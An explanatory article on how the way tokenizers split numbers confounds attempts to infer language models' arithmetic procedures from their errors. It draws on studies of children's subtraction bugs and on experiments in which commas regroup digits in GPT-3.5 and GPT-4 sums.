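# How number tokenization confounds the reading of algorithms from arithmetic errors

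## How numbers become tokens and why errors can mislead

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Before the network runs, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens, which are the network's only inputs and outputs. For numbers, a token usually holds one to three digits, so two models can receive the same number in different pieces. For example, 12345 may be split into 1|2|3|4|5, 123|45 or 12|345.

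Researchers use language models' arithmetic mistakes as evidence about how the models compute. When a model keeps going wrong in the same place, they infer that it is probably following a faulty procedure. Psychologists had earlier drawn the same inference about children's mistakes, and it works rather well with children. The inference is harder with a language model because the errors may gather where the tokenizer split the number.

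### Reading a procedure off wrong answers

The classic work, by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978), concerns children's subtraction. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) already contains the main idea, that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong one. When one boy added a column that came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. His teacher thought for much of a school year that his errors were random.

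Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call an error systematic if some procedure would produce it. They use "bug" to mean a precisely defined faulty variant of the correct procedure. Claiming that a child has a certain bug means predicting which problems on a test the child will get wrong and which wrong digits the child will write, so the bug has to generate the child's answers to the whole test.

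A child with the bug called smaller-from-larger never borrows, and in each column subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. For 81 − 38, the child calculates 8 − 1 = 7 in the units and 8 − 3 = 5 in the tens, and writes 57 instead of 43. For 15300 − 9522, the same rule gives 14222 instead of 5778. A child is unlikely to get these answers by accident, so they are good evidence that the child is following this rule.

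A single answer can still fit more than one bug. Some children borrow correctly except when the top digit is 0, when they copy the bottom digit instead. Such a child answers 80 − 27 with 67, and so does a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. A problem like 81 − 38, with no zero in the top number, tells them apart, because the first child correctly answers 43 and the second answers 57.

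Several answers can also mislead if the problems are all alike. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and try to name the pupil's bug. One team saw the answer 13 for 17 + 5. They tried two more similar sums and concluded that the pupil was adding the carry digit back into the column just worked. On this theory, the pupil works out 7 + 5 = 12, then 1 + 2 = 3, and writes 3. For 21 + 39 the theory gives 51, but the simulated pupil's answer was 15. The team dropped the theory only when they tried a wider range of sums and got 21 for 51 + 1707. Adding up every digit regardless of its column gives all three answers.

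An example in the 1977 report is directly relevant to language models. Brown and colleagues imagine a pupil who copies down an addition problem, misreads his own 9s as 7s, and correctly adds the digits he thinks he sees. If a diagnostician's account of addition leaves out the copying step, no amount of testing will identify this bug.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 nearly always got the fourth digit wrong in one class of sums, and that digit was also the first after a token boundary. They took the regularity of the errors as "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm".

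### From digits to tokens

Byte pair encoding (BPE), the oldest scheme still in use, does nothing special for numbers. It builds a vocabulary of tokens from a body of text. As Singh and Strouse describe it, the method starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merges that pair wherever it appears. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size that the designers chose beforehand. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

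This compresses ordinary prose well, but how often a string of digits occurs has little to do with place value. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, a blog post comparing tokenizers, notes that numbers up to 100 and years such as 1945 tend to get their own tokens, while rarer numbers are split into several. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an illustration in which 12345 may be a single token because it is common, while 12346 is split into 123|46.

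Most developers have since overridden BPE for digits. According to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), most models from GPT-3.5 onwards use either one token per digit or tokens of up to three digits. With three-digit tokens, the grouping can start from either end of the number. Left-to-right (L2R) chunking groups digits in threes from the front, so 12345 becomes 123|45. Right-to-left (R2L) chunking starts from the units digit and gives 12|345, the same grouping that people mark with commas.

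For closed models, the tokenization scheme must partly be inferred. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's published tokenizer, that GPT-4o and GPT-5 split numbers into chunks of three digits, starting from the left. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, only token counts were available. A d-digit number took d/3 tokens, rounded up, which fits chunks of three but does not reveal their direction, since 12345 makes two tokens either way. (Hugging Face mentions, with a question mark, a rumour that Claude chunks from the right.) For Google's Gemini 2.5, the count rose by one token per digit. Among open models, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen as single-digit, while OpenAI's open models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

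| Scheme | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Pure BPE | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo | Singh and Strouse; Hugging Face for GPT-2 |
| Single-digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 | Singh and Strouse; Hugging Face; Dutulescu and colleagues; Bie and colleagues |
| L2R chunks of three | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, OpenAI's open models, Llama 3 | Singh and Strouse; Bie and colleagues; Dutulescu and colleagues; Hugging Face |
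| Chunks of three, direction unconfirmed | Claude Opus 4.1 | Bie and colleagues |

The entries hold for the versions named, and the latest entries date from January 2026. They may not hold for later models of the same name, because tokenization can change between versions. Meta's Llama switched from single digits to chunks of three between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Singh and Strouse listed Claude 2.1 under pure BPE, but Claude's tokenization had evidently changed by Opus 4.1.

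Tokenization affects a model's output as well as its input. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the system appends to the text before the next run. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates the effect with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens receives four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and has to produce all of 578 in one pass. A model with single-digit tokens receives eight tokens and produces 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, with any earlier digits of the answer included in its input.

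Either way, the model writes the most significant digits first, while carries move from right to left. In 347 + 238 = 585, the single-digit model must write the 8 in the tens place before the units digit, even though the 8 depends on the carry from the units. A child adding in columns starts with the units, so they already know the carry when they write the tens digit.

### Where the boundaries fall

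Call the place where one token ends and the next begins a token boundary. Under L2R chunking, the place value of a boundary depends on how long the number is. To see this, take a number with d digits. The k-th digit from the left stands in the place 10^(d−k), and the i-th full token ends with digit number 3i, so it ends at the place

10^(d−3i).

The token 123 stands for 1,230 in 1234, for 12,300 in 12345 and for 123,000 in 123456. Only the tokens that follow it determine which value it has.

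Suppose a second number has e digits. The i-th token of the first number ends at the same decimal place as the j-th token of the second when d − 3i = e − 3j, or d − e = 3(i − j). So token boundaries inside the two numbers can coincide only if their lengths differ by a multiple of three.

R2L chunking removes the dependence on the number's length. The j-th token from the right always covers the places from 10^(3j−3) to 10^(3j−1), so the boundaries fall where the commas would. Single-digit tokens also avoid the problem because each place has its own token, although a model still has to know a number's length to tell what its first digit is worth.

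A boundary mismatch occurs when the tokens of an answer cover different place values from the tokens of the numbers being added. It can occur when the answer has more digits than the addends. For example, 999 and 111 are single tokens, but their sum, 1110, is split into 111|0 under L2R and 1|110 under R2L. (A footnote in the Hugging Face post reverses these two.) Under R2L, the last token of the answer covers the hundreds, tens and units, as the addends' tokens do. Under L2R, 111 covers the thousands, hundreds and tens, and 0 covers the units, so neither token lines up with those of the addends.

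Hugging Face's own longer example shows how much extra work a mismatch can make. Under L2R, 3789 + 8791 = 12580 reads

378|9 + 879|1 = 125|80.

Under L2R, 3789 + 8791 is split as 378|9 + 879|1. Adding the leading tokens gives 378 + 879 = 1257, and the carry from 9 + 1 makes it 1258. The first output token has to be 125, so the remaining 8 joins the 0 in the next token. Under R2L the sum is 3|789 + 8|791 = 12|580. Here 789 + 791 = 1580 supplies the 580 and a carry, and 3 + 8 + 1 supplies the 12, so only an ordinary carry moves between chunks. Hugging Face calls the L2R situation misalignment, but a model can face a boundary mismatch and still answer correctly, so the word is better kept for a wrong answer that fits adding the two numbers with one of them shifted by some digits.

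Mismatches are common under left-to-right (L2R) tokenization. They occur whenever the sum of two equal-length numbers has an extra digit, which happens for about 60% of random pairs.

### One error table, several procedures

A confound is a factor that varies along with the supposed cause of a result and could produce the same result. Tokenization is a confound in arithmetic errors because a model's answer depends on both how the tokenizer splits a sum into tokens and what procedure the model applies to those tokens. A table of errors covers many sums but only one tokenizer, so we cannot use it to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the tokenizer.

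Suppose a model with L2R chunking does well on sums of two equally long numbers, except when the answer has an extra digit. The model may be mishandling a carry out of the leading column, or it may be mishandling boundary mismatches. Both explanations fit every row of the table, because with addends of equal length the answer gains a digit exactly when the leading column carries, and under L2R the boundaries shift exactly when the answer gains a digit. Testing another thousand sums of this kind would not show which explanation is right. The BUGGY team, whose test sums all had the same feature, faced the same problem.

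Researchers often ignore the tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Eleven mentioned how the models under test tokenized numbers. Another 83 compared models with single-digit tokens to models with multi-digit tokens without noting the difference.

Splitting the same numbers into tokens differently can test which explanation is right. Regrouping 378|9 + 879|1 as 3|789 + 8|791 removes the boundary mismatch but leaves the digits and carries unchanged. If the carry out of the leading column caused the errors, the model should still fail on such sums, with the wrong digits in the same columns as before. If the mismatch caused them, accuracy on the longer answers should rise to roughly the level of the rest.

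Errors that cluster at token boundaries can be tested more precisely by changing how the digits are grouped. In an eight-digit answer, the boundaries fall after the third and sixth digits with left-to-right (L2R) grouping, and after the second and fifth with right-to-left (R2L) grouping. Errors tied to a particular digit column stay there when the grouping changes, but errors caused by a token boundary should move with it.

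Varying the length of the numbers is a weaker check, but it does not require changing the tokenizer. Under L2R, the first token boundary always follows the third digit from the left, whatever that digit's place value. As the numbers grow longer, errors from mishandling the hundreds should therefore stay in the hundreds place, while errors caused by the first boundary should stay next to the third digit from the left. The check is weaker because a procedure that counted digits from the left would also keep its errors near that digit. If boundaries matter, accuracy may also rise and fall in a three-digit cycle as length increases in a model that chunks in threes, but there is no reason to expect this in a model with single-digit tokens.

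It is hard to change how a number is split without changing anything else. Commas force the digits into right-to-left (R2L) groups, but they also add tokens and therefore forward passes. Retokenization gives a trained model the same text cut into different tokens, with its weights unchanged, but the new token combinations may have been rare in training. Poor results could therefore come from the new split or from the unfamiliar input. An improvement is stronger evidence that the split matters, since unfamiliar input would normally make a model worse.

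Errors that follow token boundaries are evidence against an explanation purely in terms of digits and columns, but they do not show that the model lacks a procedure. The model might add three-digit chunks systematically and fail only when it has to carry a digit from one chunk to the next. Its errors would then follow the tokens because its procedure works on tokens.

The way a tokenizer splits numbers can also influence which procedure a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into three-digit chunks, much as Llama 3 does, so a six-digit number took two tokens; the other made most numbers a single token. The experimenters tested the models with probes, small classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. The probes could recover a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10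 (the last of these is the number's last digit) from the model with three-digit tokens, but not from the one with whole-number tokens. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the tokens of the answer influence what a model learns more than those of the input do.

When tokenization helps determine which procedure a model learns, the two are not rival explanations of the model's errors. Two similar experiments can then test different things. Retokenizing the input of a trained model doesn't change its weights, so any change in the errors comes from how its existing procedure handles the new tokens. A second model trained from scratch with another tokenizer may have learned to add in a different way, and its errors may differ for that reason too.

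## GPT-3: neighbouring numbers split in different ways

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) used plain BPE for numbers, which could split two consecutive numbers into pieces of different sizes. Much of the early debate about whether language models calculate answers or merely remember them concerned models like these, and the irregular splits make the evidence from them hard to interpret.

### How plain BPE splits numbers

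GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 uses almost unchanged, has a single token for every whole number up to 521. *Convergent Evolution* lists 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999, so 181 of the numbers above 521 have no token of their own. Singh and Strouse mapped the three-digit strings for GPT-3 and found that nearly all multiples of ten have their own token, but found no other clear pattern. Few four-digit numbers have their own token, though every year from 1930 to 2020 does.

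The tokenizer splits the remaining four-digit numbers in several ways. It cuts 2249 into 2|249, 2250 into 22|50 and 2251 into 225|1. Changing one digit changes which pairs BPE can merge. The pair 50 is common in text, for instance, so it probably merges early and leaves 22 at the front.

Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, a set of measures for comparing tokenizers, proposes a way to quantify this irregularity. Take all the numbers of one length in a text. If there are N of them, and n_p of them have the splitting pattern p, their "digit split variability" is the entropy

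H = −Σ (n_p/N) log₂(n_p/N),

where the sum runs over the patterns. H is zero if every number of that length has the same pattern, as with single digits or with chunks of three from either end. The numbers 2249, 2250 and 2251 have three different patterns, so for them H = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the highest value that three numbers can give.

To see what this does to a sum, take 2249 + 2 = 2251, with each number split as it would be on its own:

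2|249 + 2 = 225|1.

In 2249 + 2, adding 2 to the token 249 gives 251. But the answer, 2251, is split into 225 and 1, so the model has to join the leading 2 to the first two digits of 251 and put the remaining 1 in the next token. If 2251 were split like 2249, the model could copy the leading 2 and then write 251. The token 2 also appears twice in the question, worth two thousand the first time and two the second.

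Now add 1 instead of 2:

2|249 + 1 = 22|50.

Here the first output token holds the copied 2 and only the first digit of 250, and the next token holds the other two digits. For a child adding in columns, the two sums are nearly identical, because both carry 1 from the units to the tens. They would also look alike under L2R chunking, which gives 224|9 + 1 = 225|0 and 224|9 + 2 = 225|1.

Under plain BPE, any sum can have a boundary mismatch, whether or not the answer gains a digit. A four-digit number can be a single token or split in two after its first, second or third digit, so a sum of two such numbers with a four-digit answer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible layouts.

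### Memorised facts or a patchwork of rules

Suppose a model gets 2249 + 1 right and 2249 + 2 wrong. A simple bug in column addition would not cause this, because both sums need the same steps. The model may have memorised one answer from its training text and never seen the other. Or it may have a collection of partial rules, one of which happens to cover 2249 + 1, a view researchers call a bag of heuristics.

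But a model with a general procedure could produce the same errors if the procedure worked on only some layouts. Because the layout changes from one number to the next, the failures would look random in a list of sums ordered by size. Sorting the sums by layout would reveal the pattern.

The irregular splits could also lead a model to learn a real patchwork of rules. A model trained on dozens of layouts may learn the common ones separately and add with many partial rules, though the same network might have learned a single rule if each digit had been its own token. Finding a bag of heuristics in GPT-3 would therefore be weak evidence of how language models add in general.

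A model that receives a number as a single token can still have information about its digits, because the network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which can carry that information. Some people argue that the model has to memorise sums such as 54 + 72 = 126 because every number in them is a single token, but this doesn't follow. *Convergent Evolution* reports that a probe on GPT-2's vectors for the 819 single-token numbers recovered the last digit almost perfectly, scoring 99.9% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9, the probe did no better than chance. So GPT-2 had learned the last digits of numbers that it received whole, although the probe does not show that it used them to add.

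### Changing only how numbers are written

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) studied the effect of splitting through comparisons that varied only the written form of the numbers. They took the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained language model from Google, and trained it further on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?". Each training set contained only 1,000 sums, and they averaged the results over five sets.

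T5's tokenizer uses a different method from BPE, but it also learned its tokens from text and has no special rule for digits. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that it might split 132 into 1|32 and 232 into 23|2.

| Written form of 832 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 832 | Poor even at two digits; zero from five digits |
| 8 3 2, or 8_3_2 | Much higher than for 832, but zero by 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 (padded to a fixed length) | About 20% at 15 digits |
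| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits; failure from 20 |
| 8 100 3 10 2, or 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Comparing 832 with 8 3 2 gives the best evidence about irregular splits, because the spaces make every digit its own token. The large gain from spacing suggests that irregular splits hurt accuracy, though the spaced answer also takes more tokens, which gives the model more forward passes. The forms in the last row add a marker after each digit for its place value (10e2 stands for hundreds). Their advantage over spaced digits cannot come from regular splitting, which spaced digits already have.

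Plain numerals did much better with more training. Nogueira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 million examples on sums of up to 30 digits, and nearly every written form exceeded 99.9% accuracy. With plain numerals, the model still got 2.1% of sums wrong, but it had clearly learned to add. Irregular splits therefore made addition much slower to learn but did not prevent it. A model that fails after 1,000 examples may have learned to handle too few of the ways numbers can be split.

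Even with place-value markers, models could still fail on numbers longer than those they were trained on. Models trained on numbers of up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit numbers. On 60-digit sums, a 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27. Irregular splitting can't explain why the model failed on longer numbers, though the notation did affect the form of the error, since plain digits have no markers to skip. Larger models and longer training examples helped, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to 50 digits got 98.8% of 60-digit additions right.

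### Accuracy and frequency

GPT-3's developers reported that it got 76.9% of two-digit additions right without any worked examples in the prompt. They argued that it was probably not reciting answers, because the exact sums rarely appeared in its training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether accuracy depends on how often the individual numbers appear in training text.

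The study used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and two smaller related models because their training data is public. It counted how often each number occurs in that data, an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile. It then tested the models on additions and multiplications in which the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each first number, it averaged the accuracy over the second numbers. Its main measure, the performance gap, is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

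With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. When Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first number and the answer occurred close together, the gap for multiplication rose to 89.9 points. Accuracy on multiplications starting with 23 and on those starting with 24 differed by more than 20 points. They argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on both. They also said that they were "not making a causal claim" and might have missed confounds.

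Splitting is a possible confound for only part of the result. GPT-J splits numbers as GPT-2 does, so every number up to 521 is a single token. The largest sum in the addition task was 99 + 50 = 149, so no number in that task was split, and the 16.8-point gap must have some other explanation.

Multiplication is harder to interpret, because the products went up to 99 × 50 = 4950 and many were large enough to be split. Between 522 and 999, the multiples of 24 include four round numbers (600, 720, 840 and 960), while those of 23 include only two (690 and 920). Round numbers nearly always have their own token, but they are also common in text and easier to work out. Any of these properties could contribute to a difference in accuracy between 23 and 24.

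Razeghi and colleagues also found a task with no gap. With 16 worked examples, GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly, but it scored 56.7% on years to months, with a gap of 58.7 points. Multiplying by ten only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned a general rule for it. If so, it did this without seeing the digits, because 37 and 370 are separate tokens with no visible digit in common. But with only 100 test cases, it might also have memorised the answers.

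### Separating frequency from splitting

The more common a number is, the more likely BPE is to keep it as a single token. If a model does worse on rare numbers, the cause may be too few training examples or the way those numbers are split. Counting how often each number appears in the training text cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A better test would compare numbers that are about equally common but differ in whether they have their own token. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on ordinary text in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. The last strings to get their own token in a BPE vocabulary are about as common as the first to miss out, so they trained models from scratch and compared strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. Having its own token made a string about 17 times more probable under a model with 57 million parameters,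 and about 2.7 times more probable under one with 850 million. Splitting therefore has an effect apart from frequency, but these figures concern the prediction of text, not the accuracy of sums.

Applying the method to arithmetic would mean putting numbers from either side of the cutoff into sums matched for size and carries. GPT-2's vocabulary has too few numbers for this. The estimates for ordinary text became stable only with at least 1,000 strings on each side. Since only about one token in fifty is a number, that would include about 20 numbers per side. An experimenter could solve this by building a tokenizer with many more numbers near the cutoff.

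Another approach is to train two models on the same text, one with irregular splits and one with single digits. Each number would then be equally frequent for both models. If the single-digit model still did worse on rare numbers, irregular splitting could not be the reason. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) released fourteen models with the same design and training data but different tokenizers, including GPT-2's. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text varied. Looking for frequency effects in an existing model with regular splits takes less compute, and Singh and Strouse found at most weak effects in one such model, GPT-3.5.

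### Which models still split numbers irregularly

The most recent pure-BPE models in Singh and Strouse's list are Claude 2.1 (2023) and the first OLMo (2024). Other models split numbers irregularly because they reuse an old tokenizer. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Meta's OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, while Pythia and MPT-7B-8k use the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, which is also a BPE tokenizer without a rule for digits. They add that the learning algorithm alone still determines how some models split numbers.

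The best-known open models, including Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, no longer split numbers irregularly. Token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show that Phi, another open model family, gives each digit its own token. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, still lists BPE as a root cause of numerical failures. Irregular splits are a plausible cause of errors in GPT-3 or Pythia, but not in Llama 3 or Qwen.

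## The wrong fourth digit in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

With GPT-3.5, OpenAI replaced irregular splits with three-digit chunks, cut from left to right. Numbers of the same length were now always split the same way, so any errors the split caused could recur at the same digit. Singh and Strouse found such an error in GPT-3.5, which almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong when a sum had more digits than either addend.

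### Moving the boundaries with commas

Singh and Strouse had the models add two numbers of 7 to 9 digits. Numbers of these lengths all take three tokens under L2R chunking. The first test had 90 sums, ten for each combination of lengths. Each prompt began with one, two, four or eight solved sums of the same form, and the model always output its most probable token. Most of the experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

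OpenAI's interface accepted text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse had to change the digit grouping through the text, by inserting commas. No token in GPT-3.5's vocabulary contains both digits and a comma, so the tokenizer has to split 8,302,080 into 8|,|302|,|080, while it splits 8302080 into 830|208|0. The solved sums also had commas, which led the model to write its answers with commas.

With eight solved sums in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the plain sums right (22 errors out of 90) and 97.8% of the sums with commas (2 errors out of 90). GPT-4 scored 84.4% (14 errors) and 98.9% (1 error). With one solved sum, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% and 95.6%, so extra examples helped more with plain numbers but closed little of the gap. A different system prompt, describing the model as an expert called MathGPT, made hardly any difference with eight examples.

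### What else the commas could have changed

Greater exposure to commas in training is a poor explanation of the gain, even though people usually write long numbers with them. To test this explanation, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed about the same, although hardly anyone writes numbers with hash signs.

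The eight solved sums in the same notation probably helped here. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 336 arithmetic problems in several number formats. For some models, correctly placed commas matched or beat plain digits. Replacing the commas with thin spaces doesn't change how GPT-4o groups the digits, but in a regression on the results it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.37. When the models also had to answer in the given format, including two solved problems in the prompt raised performance by 20–60%. An unusual separator therefore lowers accuracy even when the digit groups stay the same, at least without examples. GPT-3.5 gained from separators despite this effect.

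Commas also add forward passes, so Singh and Strouse ran two tests of whether the extra passes produced the accuracy gain. In one, they put separators in the L2R positions, as in 830,208,0 + 352,945,6, which takes the same number of tokens as the R2L version. In the other, they added one or two spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for R2L commas. Neither change brought accuracy near the R2L level, and separators in the L2R positions often made it worse.

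Each test has a weakness. A number like 830,208,0 looks like a typing mistake, and GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" it by adding zeros at the end, so some of the failures may come from misreading the question. Extra spaces avoid this problem, but they all come before the answer, so they add no forward passes between one chunk of the answer and the next. Because the tests have different weaknesses, together they are decent evidence that extra computation did not produce the gain. This may not hold for newer models, many of which did better at arithmetic in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) when the prompt included meaningless filler tokens.

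In a further experiment, the solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite a question without commas as one with commas, then answer it with commas. Accuracy was close to that on questions written with commas from the start. To rewrite 830|208|0 as 8|302|080, the model has to identify the digits in each token and regroup them. Its failures on numbers without commas therefore can't come from an inability to identify the digits inside a token.

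Singh and Strouse tested whether only the commas in the answer mattered, using examples that had a plain question and an answer with commas. This helped much less than repeating the question did, and they concluded that the model also needs to see the question in R2L form. Baeumel and colleagues, who argue that the answer's tokens matter most, cite Singh and Strouse's paper among findings that researchers usually attribute to the input, but its main comma experiment changes both the question and the answer.

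The answer-only test shows that an R2L answer is not enough by itself, but it can't show that the grouping of the answer is unimportant, because it creates a new boundary mismatch. The addends 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 are now paired with the answer 11|831|536, and no token of the answer covers the same places as a token of the addends. L2R and R2L grouping agree only for numbers whose length is a multiple of three, so every sum with a 7- or 8-digit addend has this problem.

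Singh and Strouse also tried the reverse, with commas in the question but not in the answer. GPT-3.5 got worse as it saw more examples. With one example, it followed the format only 13.3% of the time and mostly kept using commas in its answers. With eight, it followed the format 98.9% of the time and so lost the benefit of answering with commas.

### Which sums fail

Singh and Strouse noticed that many of the failed sums had an answer longer than both addends. They generated 1,300 new sums, 100 for each of 13 combinations of addend and answer lengths. The answer was as long as the longer addend in 900 of them and longer than both addends in the other 400. The solved examples now matched the length of the answer too, so GPT-3.5's prompt for each of the 400 sums included eight correct sums whose answers were also longer than both addends.

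Under L2R, GPT-3.5 got 93.8% of the 900 sums right, but only 8.25% of the 400 with longer answers. Under R2L, it made 25 errors in all 1,300. Even if all 25 were among the 400, its accuracy on those would still be about 94%.

Under L2R tokenization, when the answer is longer than the numbers being added, there is both a leading carry and a boundary mismatch. Adding commas removes only the mismatch, and GPT-3.5 then gets nearly all of these sums right, so the leading carry can't be the main difficulty.

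Singh and Strouse also found no trend in accuracy with the total number of carries under either grouping. For L2R, they left out the 400 sums with longer answers, nearly all of which came out wrong regardless of the number of carries.

A boundary mismatch does not always cause a failure, though. Consider an 8-digit number plus a 7-digit number with an 8-digit answer:

123|456|78 + 123|456|7 = 135|802|45.

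In six of the nine length combinations, which make up 600 of the 900 sums, the answer's tokens line up with those of the longer addend but not with those of the shorter one. GPT-3.5 made 56 errors on all 900 sums under L2R, so even if every error fell on these 600, it got more than 90% of them right. It could evidently handle one misaligned addend, but it failed when the answer's tokens lined up with those of neither addend.

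Citing Singh and Strouse, Meister proposes a score called three-digit boundary alignment, which compares a tokenizer's boundaries with those of R2L chunking. In a number of d digits, the ideal boundaries come after digits d − 3, d − 6 and so on, counting from the left. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of actual boundaries that are ideal, and the share of ideal boundaries that the tokenizer produces. L2R chunking scores 0 on any 7- or 8-digit number and 1 on any 9-digit number. But the score is computed for one number at a time. It is 0 for every number in 12345678 + 12345678 = 24691356, a kind of sum that GPT-3.5 handled well, and also for every number in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, a kind that it nearly always got wrong.

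### Tracing the fourth digit

GPT-3.5 failed on 367 of the 400 sums with longer answers. In 365 of these it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and sometimes it also got the fifth, sixth or seventh digit wrong. In the other two it gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length. The wrong fourth digit was off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but Singh and Strouse saw little other pattern in the errors.

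They suspected that the mismatch between the tokens of the question and those of the answer was responsible. Their own example suggests a more specific explanation, which is an inference from the layout and not one of their findings. Under L2R the sum reads

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36.

| Answer digit | Place | Digits added | Input tokens that hold them | Output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
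| 1st: 1 | ten millions | carry only | none | first |
| 2nd: 1 | millions | 8 + 3 | first | first |
| 3rd: 8 | hundred thousands | 3 + 5 | first | first |
| 4th: 3 | ten thousands | 0 + 2, plus a carry | first | second |
| 5th: 1 | thousands | 2 + 9 | second | second |
| 6th: 5 | hundreds | 0 + 4, plus a carry | second | second |
| 7th: 3 | tens | 8 + 5 | second | third |
| 8th: 6 | units | 0 + 6 | third | third |

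Adding the first tokens gives 830 + 352 = 1182, and the carry from 208 + 945 = 1153 makes it 1183. The first output token holds only three digits, 118, so the second has to start with the leftover 3 and continue with 15, the first two digits of the 153 that remains after the carry.

If the answer had not gained a digit, the second output token would have depended only on the second input tokens and perhaps a carry from the third. If GPT-3.5 has learned to use mainly the second input tokens when it produces the second output token, it would have the 15 but not the leftover 3, and it would have to guess the fourth digit.

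The probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to its output do look like those of a guess. OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable tokens at each step, with probabilities p₁ to p₅. No other token can be more probable than the fifth, which gives a lower bound on the entropy H, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

H ≥ −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − Σ pᵢ) ln p₅,

where both sums run from 1 to 5. A blind choice among ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. For the sums with a wrong fourth digit, the bound averaged 2.066. For the few that GPT-3.5 got right, it averaged 2.061, so the model was about as uncertain when it was right. Singh and Strouse suggest that it may have known the last two digits of the second token and picked the first almost at random. A success rate of 8.25% is also close to the one in ten that guessing a digit would give.

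But this explanation doesn't fully account for the seventh digit. As the table shows, the seventh digit is in the same position as the fourth, but one token later. It is the first digit of the third output token, and its operands are in the second input tokens. If that were enough to cause an error, GPT-3.5 should have got both digits wrong about equally often, but it got the seventh wrong only sometimes. Something must make the third token easier than the second, and the error counts don't show what. The explanation also has to fit the repetition experiment, in which GPT-3.5 had no trouble copying digits from an earlier token. The difficulty would have to lie in retrieving the digits and adding them in the same forward pass.

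### Off-by-one errors at the boundaries

In nearly all of GPT-3.5's remaining errors, a single digit was too high or too low by one. This was true of 24 of its 25 errors under R2L and 53 of its 56 errors under L2R on the sums without an extra digit. Singh and Strouse found that the wrong digit was the last digit of an output token in all 24 of the R2L cases and 51 of the 53 L2R cases.

In an eight-digit answer, tokens end at the third, sixth and eighth digits under L2R and at the second, fifth and eighth under R2L. So commas changed where this kind of error could occur but did not get rid of it.

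Carries between tokens would explain the position. A carry from one token changes the last digit of the token to its left, which the model has to write first. In 8|302|080 + 3|529|456, the middle token of the answer is 831, and a model that wrongly added a carry from 080 + 456 would write 832. The probabilities fit this too, since GPT-3.5 seems to have split its probability between a carry and no carry. In the off-by-one errors, the correct token was always the model's second choice, and the entropy was about 0.45, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for an even split between two tokens. The entropy was only about 0.03 on sums that it got right, excluding those with a longer answer.

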